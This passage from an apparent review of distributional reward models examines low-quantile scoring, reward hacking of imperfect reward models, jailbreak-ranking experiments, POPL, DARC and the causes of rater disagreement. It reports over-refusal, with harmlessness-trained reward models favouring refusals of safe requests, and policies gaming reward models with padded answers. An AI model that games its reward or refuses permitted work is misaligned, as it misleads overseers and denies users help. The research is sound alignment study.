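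A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that a better reward model can't remove the problem completely. It covers any two non-constant reward functions that don't rank all policies in the same order. If the set of available policies contains an open region (some policy and every small change to it), the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A low-end score is a reward function, so if the score built on the predicted spread ranks policies differently from the score built on the true spread, some change to the policy raises the first and lowers the second. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or whether training would find that change.

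Training results on this point are limited. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with PPO, quality as judged by UltraRM-13b, a separate reward model, fell quickly when the reward came from a Gaussian model trained only on comparisons. It stayed high when the Gaussian model was also trained on the coarse quality labels described earlier. Quality also fell quickly with a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, which predicts no spread, so a poorly predicted spread can't be the only cause. The coarse labels came from other AI models, whose judgment may account for part of the improvement. Fang and colleagues tested different quantiles only for choosing among sampled answers, where lower ones gave better results.

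One defence is to estimate the spread separately from the reward. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) does this for model error, using a reward model with 20 scoring heads. One head gives the reward and the variance of the other 19 sets the penalty, so an accidental error in the first head doesn't affect the penalty. A developer could likewise train one model to predict the mean of human ratings and another, using different raters, to predict their spread. This wouldn't help with mistakes that both models share.

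*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement between annotators and disagreement between models separately, and lowers an action's score for both. The method assumes a reward can be badly wrong only where measured uncertainty is high, which fails when the predicted spread is too narrow.

Pan and colleagues use the predicted range to decide how much to trust a score, without lowering the score itself. Their reward model predicts quantiles, and they use a fifth of the training data to adjust its ranges until at least 90 percent of the ratings in that part fall inside. The median serves as the reward in GRPO. Each answer's push on the policy then shrinks by the factor

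signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the answer's range, and the signal variance is the part of the variation in the group's scores that noise doesn't explain. When the two are equal, the push halves.

The paper illustrates the problem with four answers to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives 8 to a useful answer and 20 to a long one full of buzzwords. The group average is 9, so GRPO pushes the useful answer down by 0.15 and the long one up by 1.66. A wide predicted range for the long answer would reduce its push to almost nothing.

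Errors in the predicted spread affect this method much less, because a range that is too narrow can return the push on an answer to full strength but can't reverse it. The method also treats disagreement among raters differently. If an answer has a below-average median and raters disagree about it, the wide range makes the policy avoid it less, whereas a low-end score would make the policy avoid it more.

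Pan and colleagues report how well their reward model predicts scores but give no results for a trained policy. On the half of HelpSteer test answers with the narrowest ranges, the model explained 54.3 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 52.7 percent for the best rival method. They acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable when training greatly changes the kinds of answers the policy writes.

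## Does scoring by the low end favour safe answers over harmful ones?

Scoring by the low end favoured safe answers over harmful ones in the main test so far. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried their distributional reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a request it would normally refuse. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.4 percent for a distributional model that scored answers by their 1 percent quantile. The experiment was small and compared reward models without training a policy on any of them.

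### The 2023 experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues chose jailbreaks because Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had shown earlier in 2023 that many of them work by pitting a chatbot's helpfulness training against its harmlessness training. The pooled Anthropic conversation data contains the same conflict, though it is hidden.

Wei and colleagues had collected answers from ChatGPT and Claude to a set of jailbreak prompts and labelled each answer as good or bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the prompts on which one chatbot behaved well and the other badly, which gave them 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the harmful answer higher.

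They also measured helpfulness accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that human raters chose as more helpful. These comparisons came from the helpfulness test data, where most requests are harmless.

All the reward models were fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Wrong pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
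|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 98 | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 7 | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |
| Gaussian | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 57 | 68.4% |
| Gaussian | Both | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 38 | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 60 | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 25 | 66.2% |

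A low jailbreak rate isn't enough by itself. The model trained only on harmlessness has the lowest rate, but it picks the more helpful answer 49.5 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The two cautious scores are only about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model.

Predicting a range helped only when the developers used its low end. When scored by the mean, both distributional models ranked harmful answers first more often than the ordinary model did. Switching to a distributional reward model but keeping the mean as the reward could therefore make the reward less safe.

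With 187 pairs, each jailbreak rate has a standard error of about 3 points. The cautious Gaussian model made nine fewer mistakes than the ordinary model, which could easily be chance. The cautious categorical model made 22 fewer, a difference of nearly three standard errors if the two models' mistakes were independent. The published table has one figure per model, so it doesn't show how much the rates vary between training runs.

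### Why a harmful answer gets a wide range

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the stop-sign request, which the jailbreak disguises as a request for an encyclopedia article. The ordinary model scored the article above a polite refusal. The Gaussian model also gave the article a higher mean, but the article's standard deviation was much larger too, so its 1 percent quantile was below the refusal's.

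The Gaussian formula explains how the mean and the spread can rise together. Suppose every rival answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then an answer with mean μ and standard deviation s beats a rival with probability Φ(μ/√(s² + 1)). A wide spread pulls this probability towards 50 percent, so an answer that divides people needs a higher mean to reach a given win rate above 50 percent. Here is an invented example:

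| Answer | Win rate against rivals | Standard deviation | Mean that fits the win rate | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 55% | 3 | 0.40 | −6.58 |
| Refusal | 57% | 1 | 0.25 | −2.08 |

An ordinary reward model orders answers by win rate, so it ranks the refusal first. The Gaussian model ranks the harmful answer first by its mean, but the refusal first by its 1 percent quantile. This may be why the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by the mean.

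Suppose also that the two criteria are split between raters, so that half judge only helpfulness and half judge only harm. The helpfulness raters give the stop-sign article a 9 and the refusal a 3, and the harm raters give them a 2 and a 7. The article has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. But because each criterion accounts for half of the ratings, the 1 percent quantile is the lower of the two ratings, and the refusal scores higher, 3 against 2.

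Scoring by the low end doesn't always favour the safe answer, because a refusal divides the raters as well. If the helpfulness group gave the refusal a 1, its low quantile would be 1 and the harmful answer would win. The method favours the refusal when the raters who judge harm dislike the harmful answer more than the raters who judge helpfulness dislike the refusal. The helpfulness instructions in this experiment may have made that more likely, because they asked for honest and polite answers and warned against made-up facts, and a polite refusal does fairly well by those standards.

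### The harm has to appear as disagreement

A low-end score can add information beyond the mean only when raters disagree. If everyone recognizes an answer as harmful, its mean is already low. Harmlessness judgments in MultiPref are mostly unanimous, which suggests that such agreement is common.

Scoring by the low end doesn't help if no rater notices the harm, and it can make things worse. Suppose a well-written medical answer contains a wrong dose, and everyone gives it an 8. A safer answer, which tells the user to ask a pharmacist, gets a 7 from half the raters and a 5 from the other half. The dangerous answer wins by 8 to 6 on the mean and by 8 to 5 on the 1 percent quantile. Its 1 percent quantile stays at 8 even if one rater in 200 spots the wrong dose.

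The jailbreak experiment suited the method well because the experimenters had used the GPT-3.5 relabelling described earlier to increase disagreement in the data. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63 percent of the time, close to how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters. In the original data, where the prompt usually reveals the criterion, the predicted range for a harmful answer would probably be narrower, and the low quantile would have less effect.

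The two criteria still conflict in the original data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 ordinary reward models on it, using six small language models, three random seeds and three training sets (helpfulness, harmlessness and both). Of the test cases that at least one single-criterion model got right, the mixed models, trained on both criteria, got 62 percent right on harmlessness tests and 57 percent on helpfulness tests. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one criterion were also among the most active for the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness model into a mixed model moved the mixed model's scores in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness model moved them in the other.

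A developer who knows which criterion each rater used doesn't need to infer the conflict from a predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the developer could train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine their scores explicitly. Their method is meant for cases where nobody recorded the criterion, for example because raters understood the same instructions differently.

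*RVPO* (2026) describes a way to train a policy on several known criteria. It scores each answer on each criterion, rescales the scores within a group of answers to the same prompt, and combines them with a soft minimum, a kind of average that leans towards the lowest score. As a coefficient k approaches zero, the result approaches the mean over the criteria, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest score. In one setting, each prompt has its own list of 5 to 17 criteria.

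### False alarms

The 1 percent quantile reflects the lower-scoring of the two criteria whether or not the harm is real. For example, a question about how to kill a process on a computer sounds dangerous but is innocent. If the raters who judge harm give a useful answer a 2 because of how it sounds, and the other ratings match those in the stop-sign example, ranking by the low quantile again puts the refusal first.

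Reward models trained only on harmlessness very often score refusals above answers to safe requests. Tanwar and Atanasova tested theirs on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous. The models scored the refusal higher 98.7 percent of the time when refusing was right, but scored the answer higher only 5.8 percent of the time when answering was right. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families that output a single score, so larger models may do better. But if a distributional model learned to score harm similarly, its low end would favour refusing many reasonable requests.

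Neither the helpfulness accuracy in the 2023 experiment nor the results on the jailbreak pairs would show whether a reward model had simply learned to score refusals highly whenever a request looked suspicious. Such a model would do well on both tests, because most of the helpfulness requests neither were harmful nor sounded harmful, and refusing was typically the right choice in the jailbreak pairs.

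### Pareto-optimal preference learning

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, tried a different way to get a range of scores on the same jailbreak pairs. Their method, POPL, learns many complete reward functions, each of which should fit a different group of raters. For the language-model test, the functions differed only in the last layer of a Llama-2 reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had already trained. Selection works as follows:

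1. Start with 1,000 random candidate functions and put the human comparisons in a random order.
2. Keep the candidates that rank the first pair as the rater did, then, among those, the ones that get the second pair right, and so on. Skip any comparison that every remaining candidate gets wrong, because it probably conflicts with an earlier one.
3. When one candidate is left, copy it into the next generation.
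4. Repeat with new random orders until the next generation is full, add small random changes, and start again.

The first comparisons have priority, so one order may select a function that fits the helpfulness raters, and another a function that fits the harmlessness raters. After 100 generations, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues drew 100 functions at random and scored each answer by either the mean or the 10th percentile of the 100 scores.

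They compared POPL with Bayesian reward extrapolation (B-REx), an older method that also samples many reward functions but assumes one true function explains all the comparisons, apart from random noise.

| Method | Jailbreak rate, mean | Helpfulness accuracy, mean | Jailbreak rate, 10th percentile | Helpfulness accuracy, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% | 15.0% | 65.7% |
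| B-REx | 28.3% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 50.4% |

At the 10th percentile, POPL ranked 28 of the 187 pairs wrongly, three more than the categorical model did at the 1 percent quantile. Switching from the ordinary model's score to POPL's mean removed 14 mistakes, and switching from the mean to the 10th percentile removed five more, so most of the improvement did not come from scoring by the low end. A developer may therefore get part of the safety benefit by combining conflicting comparisons better, whatever score they use afterwards.

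The B-REx range mainly reflects uncertainty about a single reward function, so taking its low end is model-error pessimism. Using the low end removed only one mistake and reduced helpfulness accuracy to about the level of guessing. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to its assumption about noise, which doesn't fit conflicting preferences. This supports the view that the range has to come from disagreement to be useful against jailbreaks, but it is a single result from a small set of pairs.

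The paper's figures for the ordinary, Gaussian and categorical models match those of Siththaranjan and colleagues exactly, and POPL builds on their trained model, so the paper isn't an independent replication of the 2023 result.

### A newer reward model

Wang and colleagues tested a cautious score on a newer distributional reward model and a broader set of harmful requests from the RMB benchmark. They had the model choose the best of two or three answers, first by the mean and then by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations.

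| Test | Answers to choose from | Accuracy with the mean | Accuracy with the cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 2 | 74.48% | 74.72% |
| Harmlessness | 3 | 62.49% | 62.79% |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 79.99% | 80.28% |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 68.23% | 68.61% |

The cautious score was always better, but by less than half a point. Its advantage was slightly larger on helpfulness than on harmlessness, so there is no sign that it especially favours safe answers.

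The result doesn't contradict the 2023 experiment, because the two tests differ in both the penalty and the safe answers. Wang and colleagues used a much milder penalty, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. For a bell curve, that is the 34 percent quantile, far above the 1 percent quantile of the earlier test. As for the safe answers, *RMB* (2024) favours the one that offers more guidance when two answers are equally harmless, so a bare refusal can be the wrong choice. The same paper reports that among the strongest reward models, those that do well on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness, a conflict that a cautious score is supposed to handle.

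### From ranking answers to training a policy

In their abstract, Siththaranjan and colleagues write that applying their method to RLHF "significantly reduces subsequent jailbreak vulnerability". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they trained reward models but did not train a policy on them. They reasoned that if a reward model scores a jailbroken answer above a safe one, a policy trained on it will tend to write the jailbroken answer.

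That is plausible, but ranking the safe answer first in a given pair doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will be safe, because it may still learn to give another harmful answer whose spread the reward model underestimates. The safe and harmful answers in the test also came from the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and a newly trained policy may write quite different ones.

The closest test with a trained policy is the one by Xu and colleagues described earlier. On harmful prompts, cautious training on a Gaussian distributional model did somewhat better than ordinary RLHF, though not by a clear margin. This is the same direction as the 2023 result, but the training labels already gave priority to the safer answer, which resolved much of the conflict between helpfulness and harm before training.

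Other trained policies provide less evidence. Wang and colleagues trained one with their reward model and tested it on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which both measure general quality. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, against 73.6 for a policy trained with the better of two ordinary reward models. Chittepu and colleagues did measure safety, but their experiments concern a policy's rare harmful answers, not disagreement between raters.

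### Detection as the main use

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe detection as the first step in dealing with hidden context. They recommend that developers read the answers with the widest predicted ranges to learn what divides the raters, and they present the low quantile as a further, concrete use of the same information. In his December 2023 talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell called detection "kind of the main utility" of the method and said that high variance should prompt developers to look at their data more carefully and perhaps record more of the context.

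Wang and colleagues' results also support this use. They estimated from the predicted ranges how likely each of the model's choices was to be wrong, and set aside the 30 percent that were most uncertain. On the rest, accuracy on the harmlessness tests rose from 61.2 to 68.2 percent when the model chose among several answers and from 74.0 to 78.5 percent when it compared two. Penalizing spread had raised harmlessness accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The two gains aren't directly comparable, since a person or another system would still have to decide the cases they set aside.

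## What happened when people rated the cautious choices?

Of the experiments described so far, only the one by Zou and colleagues asked people to rate the answers that a cautious method produced. Their method, DARC, samples several answers to a prompt, estimates the range of ratings each would get, and picks one as best-of-n does, but with a cautious score in place of the mean. It doesn't train the policy. People gave its best version an average rating of 8.08 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for ordinary best-of-n, and they disagreed less about the answers.

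### Three rules for choosing an answer

DARC uses the entropic value, the cautious average defined earlier, and the gap between an answer's mean and its entropic value. The gap grows as raters disagree more. The method has three versions:

- The entropic rule returns the answer with the highest entropic value.
- The cap rule discards every answer whose gap is above a limit τ, then returns the remaining answer with the highest entropic value. If every gap is above the limit, it keeps them all.
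- The ε rule keeps every answer whose entropic value is within ε of the best one, then returns the answer with the smallest standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes answer A from the earlier examples, which 90 percent of raters give a 9 and the rest a 1, and two new answers. Half the raters give answer G a 9 and half give it a 7. Sixty percent give answer H an 8 and the rest a 7. With β = 0.5, each rule makes a different choice from ordinary best-of-n:

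| Answer | Mean | Entropic value | Gap | Standard deviation | Rule that returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 5.30 | 2.90 | 2.40 | Ordinary best-of-n |
| G | 8.0 | 7.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 | Entropic rule |
| H | 7.6 | 7.54 | 0.06 | 0.49 | Cap rule (τ = 0.1) and ε rule (ε = 0.25) |

Here, more caution means a lower average rating. Like the spread penalty, the ε rule can penalize high ratings. If everyone gives one answer a 7, while 90 percent of raters give another a 7 and 10 percent give it a 9, the entropic values are 7 and 7.13. The ε rule returns the first answer, although nobody prefers it.

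Zou and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to 0.25 by default. They set τ separately for each prompt to keep only the quarter of answers with the smallest gaps.

### The test with human raters

The raters had varied backgrounds and trained on a shared set of criteria. They didn't know which method had produced an answer. About a tenth of their work consisted of hidden checks, and Zou and colleagues discarded the ratings of people who failed too many. Five people rated each answer from 0 to 10. The study used one group of raters to choose answers and another to evaluate them, so a rule couldn't look good merely by picking answers that its own raters happened to overrate.

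Zou and colleagues report results on 500 prompts, which they attribute to MT-Bench, but the original MT-Bench has only 80 questions. They don't say how many raters there were in total or how they divided them between choosing and evaluating.

| Method | Average rating | Average standard deviation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-n | 7.56 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-n on a random subset of the answers | 7.79 | 0.63 |
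| Penalty for unusual answers | 7.82 | 0.61 |
| Entropic rule | 7.84 | 0.60 |
| Cap rule | 7.83 | 0.58 |
| ε rule | 8.08 | 0.55 |

Zou and colleagues also sorted the prompts into fifths by how much people disagreed about the ordinary best-of-n answer. The table compares the ε rule with ordinary best-of-n on the 100 prompts in each fifth.

| Prompts | Average gain | Higher rating | Tie | Lower rating |
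|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least contested | 0.125 | 11 | 80 | 9 |
| Second fifth | 0.236 | 17 | 71 | 12 |
| Third fifth | 0.451 | 34 | 55 | 11 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.755 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Most contested | 1.037 | 51 | 45 | 4 |

Across all 500 prompts, the ε rule did better on 155, worse on 44 and tied on 301, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the ties probably occurred because both methods chose the same answer.

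Part of the rise from the top row to the bottom may be a statistical artifact. When the average rating is near 8 out of 10, a wide spread usually means that one or two people gave a low rating, sometimes by chance. Those chance low ratings wouldn't carry over to a different answer. If Zou and colleagues used the same ratings to sort the prompts and to measure the gain, this effect would exaggerate the gain on contested prompts and understate it on the others, without changing the overall average gain.

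The size of the overall gain is less certain than the table suggests. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues compare the ε rule with ordinary best-of-n again, also using the average of human ratings on 500 prompts. The ε rule still does better, but its average gain is only 0.130, a quarter of the gain in the table. On the most contested fifth of prompts, the gain is 0.347. They don't explain why the two comparisons differ.

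### Why the average rating rose

Ordinary best-of-n returns the answer with the highest estimated mean rating. If the estimates were correct, no other choice from the same answers could have a higher average rating. The cautious rules' choices were rated higher on average, so the estimates were wrong and overrated the answers those rules avoided.

The automated test supports this reasoning. Zou and colleagues tested policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of prompts. The same reward model chose the answers and scored them, so its estimates were correct by definition. The ε rule lowered the average score in all four comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.14 points, and reduced the spread of scores across rewordings by 16 to 25 percent. A policy with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. However, in the test with three reward models described earlier, the average score rose by 0.16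 under the ε rule. Zou and colleagues do not clearly explain that rise.

Zou and colleagues argue that estimates go wrong for contested answers because a few ratings give a less reliable average when raters disagree. Suppose everyone gives one answer a 7, while half of all raters give another a 9 and half give it a 4, for a true mean of 6.5. If three people rate each answer, the contested one gets the higher sample average when at least two of them like it, which happens half the time. Choosing by the sample average therefore gives a true average of 6.75. The entropic rule with β = 1 picks the contested answer only when all three raters like it, which happens one time in eight, so its choices have a true average of 6.94. With hundreds of raters, both rules would choose the first answer and the entropic rule would lose its advantage.

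That explanation applies if the answers were chosen using human ratings, but they may have been chosen using a reward model. For the ε rule, an appendix table lists exactly the same four results as the main human test, and in the appendix the rule chooses answers using a reward model and reworded text. If so, the gain may come largely from avoiding the reward model's errors. In the human test, searching a random subset of the answers raised the average rating by 0.23, and penalizing unusual answers raised it by 0.26, although neither method considers disagreement. The entropic rule's gain was only slightly larger, at 0.28, and only the ε rule did clearly better.

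The results for retrained policies also fit this explanation. Zou and colleagues trained a policy with rDPO, a version of direct preference optimization that allows for some mislabeled comparisons. The policy's ordinary best-of-n answers already had an average rating of 8.17, which left the ε rule little to correct. Adding the rule left the average almost unchanged, at 8.15, but reduced the standard deviation between raters from 0.69 to 0.58.

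A third reason is that some contested answers had a flaw that only some raters minded. One prompt asked how to transpose a product of two matrices. Both methods gave the correct formula, but the ordinary best-of-n answer added a long worked example. One rater gave it an 8 and praised its thoroughness, another gave it a 3 and found it repetitive, and the average was 6.0. The ε rule's shorter answer got only 7s and 8s, for an average of 7.4.

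Another prompt asked whether the ATF, the American agency that regulates firearms, violates people's rights. The ordinary best-of-n answer argued that it does and was rated 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The ε rule's answer described the agency's legal basis, acknowledged the debate, and was rated 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The average rose from 5.0 to 7.2 (the paper prints 7.6). If the raters are listed in the same order both times, only the person who gave the 9 liked the new answer less. Zou and colleagues selected these cases, so they show how the average can rise, but not how often it rises this way.

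### What the tail result measures

Zou and colleagues also report a 10 percent CVaR, the mean of the lowest tenth of the chosen answers' average ratings. It rose from 6.73 with ordinary best-of-n to 7.62 with the ε rule. With 500 prompts, it covers the 50 answers with the lowest averages. Because each answer's ratings are averaged first, this measure can miss answers that one person strongly disliked. For example, an answer rated 10, 10, 10, 10 and 2 has an average of 8.4, so it would fall outside the tail for both methods.

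The result therefore doesn't show that the least satisfied raters gained, but the means and standard deviations are indirect evidence that they did. For any five ratings with mean m and standard deviation s, the lowest is between m − 1.79s and m − 0.45s. If five people evaluated each answer, the lowest rating averaged between 6.4 and 7.3 for ordinary best-of-n and between 7.1 and 7.8 for the ε rule. These ranges barely overlap, so the average lowest rating was very probably higher under the ε rule.

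However, the lowest rating may come from a different person on each prompt, so even this wouldn't show that a group of people with lasting objections benefited. The raters also disagreed little to begin with. Zou and colleagues separately measured disagreement over five candidate answers to each prompt. On about 80 percent of the MT-Bench prompts, even the most contested answer's ratings had a standard deviation below about 0.9 points.

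### Rewording as a substitute for disagreement

A developer rarely has five human ratings of every candidate answer. When ratings are missing, DARC uses the proxy described earlier, the standard deviation of a reward model's scores across rewordings of the answer. A language model writes the rewordings, eight per answer by default, without changing the meaning, numbers or names. Zou and colleagues report that the proxy adds 2 percent to the running time, but that figure appears to cover only the scoring, not writing the rewordings.

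The researchers tested the proxy by comparing it with the standard deviation of human ratings of the ordinary best-of-n answers. The rank correlation, where 1 means the two measures put the answers in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated, was 0.65. It fell to 0.41 after controlling for the answers' average scores and lengths, which can affect both measures. Of the 100 prompts that divided people most, 64 were also among the proxy's top 100, compared with 20 expected by chance. Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.31. For data that follow a bell curve, that would correspond to a rank correlation of about 0.46, so 0.65 may somewhat overstate the agreement.

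The largest mismatch between the proxy and the spread of human ratings was on a riddle about overtaking the second person in a race. The answer was correct and all its human ratings were the same, but the proxy was 3.2 because the reward model's score depended heavily on the wording. On a probability question whose answer broke off before the final number, the proxy was 0, but the human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.64.

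Zou and colleagues regard cases like the unfinished answer as errors that other checks should catch, not as disagreements over preferences. But the proxy also missed a disagreement over taste. Ratings of a list of activities for introducing children to famous paintings had a standard deviation of 1.0, while the proxy was 0.03.

Predicting disagreement from text is difficult for other methods too. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tested models that predict the variance of people's ratings from the item alone, and found a moderate positive correlation between the predicted and actual variance. Variance was harder to predict for items on which people took opposing sides, and the models often underestimated how much those people disagreed. A cautious rule that relies on such predictions may therefore be weakest when raters split into two opposing groups.

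Zou and colleagues tested whether DARC depends on an accurate proxy by sorting the prompts by how closely the proxy's disagreement matched human disagreement. The ε rule raised the mean rating minus 1.99 standard deviations by 0.85 on the best-matched prompts and by 0.65 on the worst-matched ones. They take this as a sign of robustness. It is also a reason to doubt that detecting disagreement explains most of the gain, since the gain was still about three-quarters as large when the proxy detected disagreement badly.

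They also tried rewordings that remove padding, flattery and rigid formatting, which reward models tend to overrate. Using these for half of the rewordings raised the correlation with human disagreement from 0.46 to 0.57 on a set of prompts chosen to expose such errors. With this change, the ε rule's average rating on all prompts fell from 8.08 to 7.96, and the standard deviation between raters fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

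### A ridesharing simulation

*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) applies a similar idea to matching drivers with riders. A platform predicts when a driver will arrive, but drivers choose their own routes, so some arrive earlier or later than predicted. The method learns a range of driver preferences from the share of drivers who take each road. It then simulates many possible sets of drivers and picks the assignment with the lowest average cost in the worst 5 percent of simulations. Unlike the CVaR that DARC reports, this CVaR is taken over differences between people.

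No people took part, because the drivers were simulated. Hudson and colleagues measured "post-decision surprise", the squared difference between the expected cost that the platform predicted and the true expected cost. Their method reduced it by a factor of 2.4 to 114 compared with a plan that used the drivers' true average preferences but ignored their variation and the risk, and by a factor of 1.6 to 25 compared with other risk-averse methods.

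These figures measure how well the platform predicted costs, not how low the costs were. The new method differs from the average-preference plan both in using the whole range of preferences and in avoiding risk. Hudson and colleagues didn't test a plan that used the whole range without avoiding risk, so the benefit of caution alone is unknown.

The other risk-averse methods learned the spread badly. As a result, they rarely made drivers late but often made them early, and they got worse with more training data. Hudson and colleagues think these methods learned a reversed relationship between a road's features and its spread. They predicted roads with either a high cost or a high spread, when real roads tended to have both, and this made their assignments too cautious.

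## Who is in the low end, and can a reward model estimate it?

The lowest ratings of an answer may come from people it would harm, people who dislike its style, or people who misread it. In two datasets where researchers studied why raters disagreed, most of the disagreement involved style or unclear requests. Reward models can identify divisive answers somewhat better than chance. But the tests described below measure overall spread or compare whole distributions, and none checks the lowest few percent of ratings.

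### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* studies why people disagree about chatbot answers, using two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four people judged each pair, choosing an answer or calling a tie, and marked whether their preference was strong or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The paper treats a one-point gap between a person's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one.

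A pair counted as diverging if people preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent did. People strongly preferred opposite answers in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of the divergence. Three of them labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the causes was moderate.

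| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Claims that the chatbot is unable to help | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
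| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because a disagreement can have several causes. Each share is rough because the samples are small. More than 75 percent of the disagreements involved factors such as length, technical level or an unclear request. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the server and the other imitated its command prompt.

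A low quantile doesn't distinguish these causes. If a tenth of raters give one answer a 1 because it is long, and a tenth give another answer a 1 because it is dangerous, both answers have a 5 percent quantile of 1. Because disagreements over style are more common than disagreements over safety, training on a low quantile of overall ratings would probably change mainly the length and format of answers. With HelpSteer2, it might do little to reduce harm, since the researchers found no safety disagreements in their sample.

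A low-end score is most useful when a response contains an error. Raters often disagree about these responses because some of them missed the mistake or thought it unimportant, so the low ratings may come from raters who noticed it.

The table counts disagreements but doesn't show how low the lowest ratings were, and severe splits may have a different mix of causes. The researchers trained a reward model on the HelpSteer2 ratings and used it to score five chatbots' answers to WildBench, a set of real user requests. They then read the 50 requests whose answers had the highest predicted chance of dividing raters between a 1 and a 5. Of these, 42 percent involved a conflict between complying and refusing, and 16 percent were unclear. Refusals might therefore affect a low quantile more often than the table suggests, though the low rating in such a case may be for the refusal.

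A developer who wants caution about harm but not about style can ask raters about each separately, then combine a low quantile of the harm ratings with the mean of the style ratings. The low quantile may add little, since MultiPref's raters mostly agreed about harm.

### Too few ratings to see the tail

If four randomly chosen people rate an answer, there is only a 4 percent chance that at least one of them belongs to the least favourable 1 percent of the population. It takes 299 raters to raise that chance to 95 percent, or 59 if the group is the least favourable 5 percent instead.

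A reward model doesn't need that many ratings of every answer, since it also learns from ratings of similar answers. If 1 percent of people hate bulleted lists, their low ratings will appear among the ratings of thousands of lists. But an objection to one particular answer may never appear in the data, and the model then has to infer the low end from the ratings it has and an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

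That assumption can matter more than the data. All four answers below have a mean rating of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 on a 10-point scale:

| Ratings | 1% quantile |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.3 |
| 20% of raters give a 2, 80% give a 7 | 2 |
| Half give a 4, half give an 8 | 4 |
| 80% give a 5, 20% give a 10 | 5 |

A Gaussian reward model that estimated the mean and standard deviation perfectly would give all four answers a 1 percent quantile of 1.3. That would be nearly right for the second answer but almost 4 points too low for the last one, which nobody rated below 5. Less tidy two-peaked ratings can cause the same problem. If each half of the raters in the third row followed a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the overall mean and spread stayed the same, the 1 percent quantile would be 3.0.

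The bell curve can also fail to show that some raters are unhappy. Answer C, which 97 percent of people rate 8 and 3 percent rate 1, has a mean of 7.79 and a standard deviation of 1.19. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has a 1 percent quantile of 5.0, but the true quantile is 1.

In general, if the mean is μ and the standard deviation is s, the α-quantile can be anywhere between

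μ − s·√((1 − α)/α) and μ + s·√(α/(1 − α))

For the 1 percent quantile, this range runs from 9.95 standard deviations below the mean to 0.10 above it. For the 20 percent quantile, it runs from 2 below to 0.5 above, so the estimate at a milder risk level depends much less on the assumed shape of the distribution. A bounded rating scale narrows the range further.

A categorical reward model can represent all of these shapes, at least approximately, but it has to estimate very small probabilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a bonus for spreading probability across the levels. If that bonus pushes 1 percent of the probability into the lowest level, the 1 percent quantile is the lowest possible score, whatever raters think of the answer. The diffusion reward model of Wang and colleagues makes 32 draws per answer, so its 1 percent quantile is the lowest draw, which is closer to a 3 percent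 quantile.

### What comparisons can't reveal

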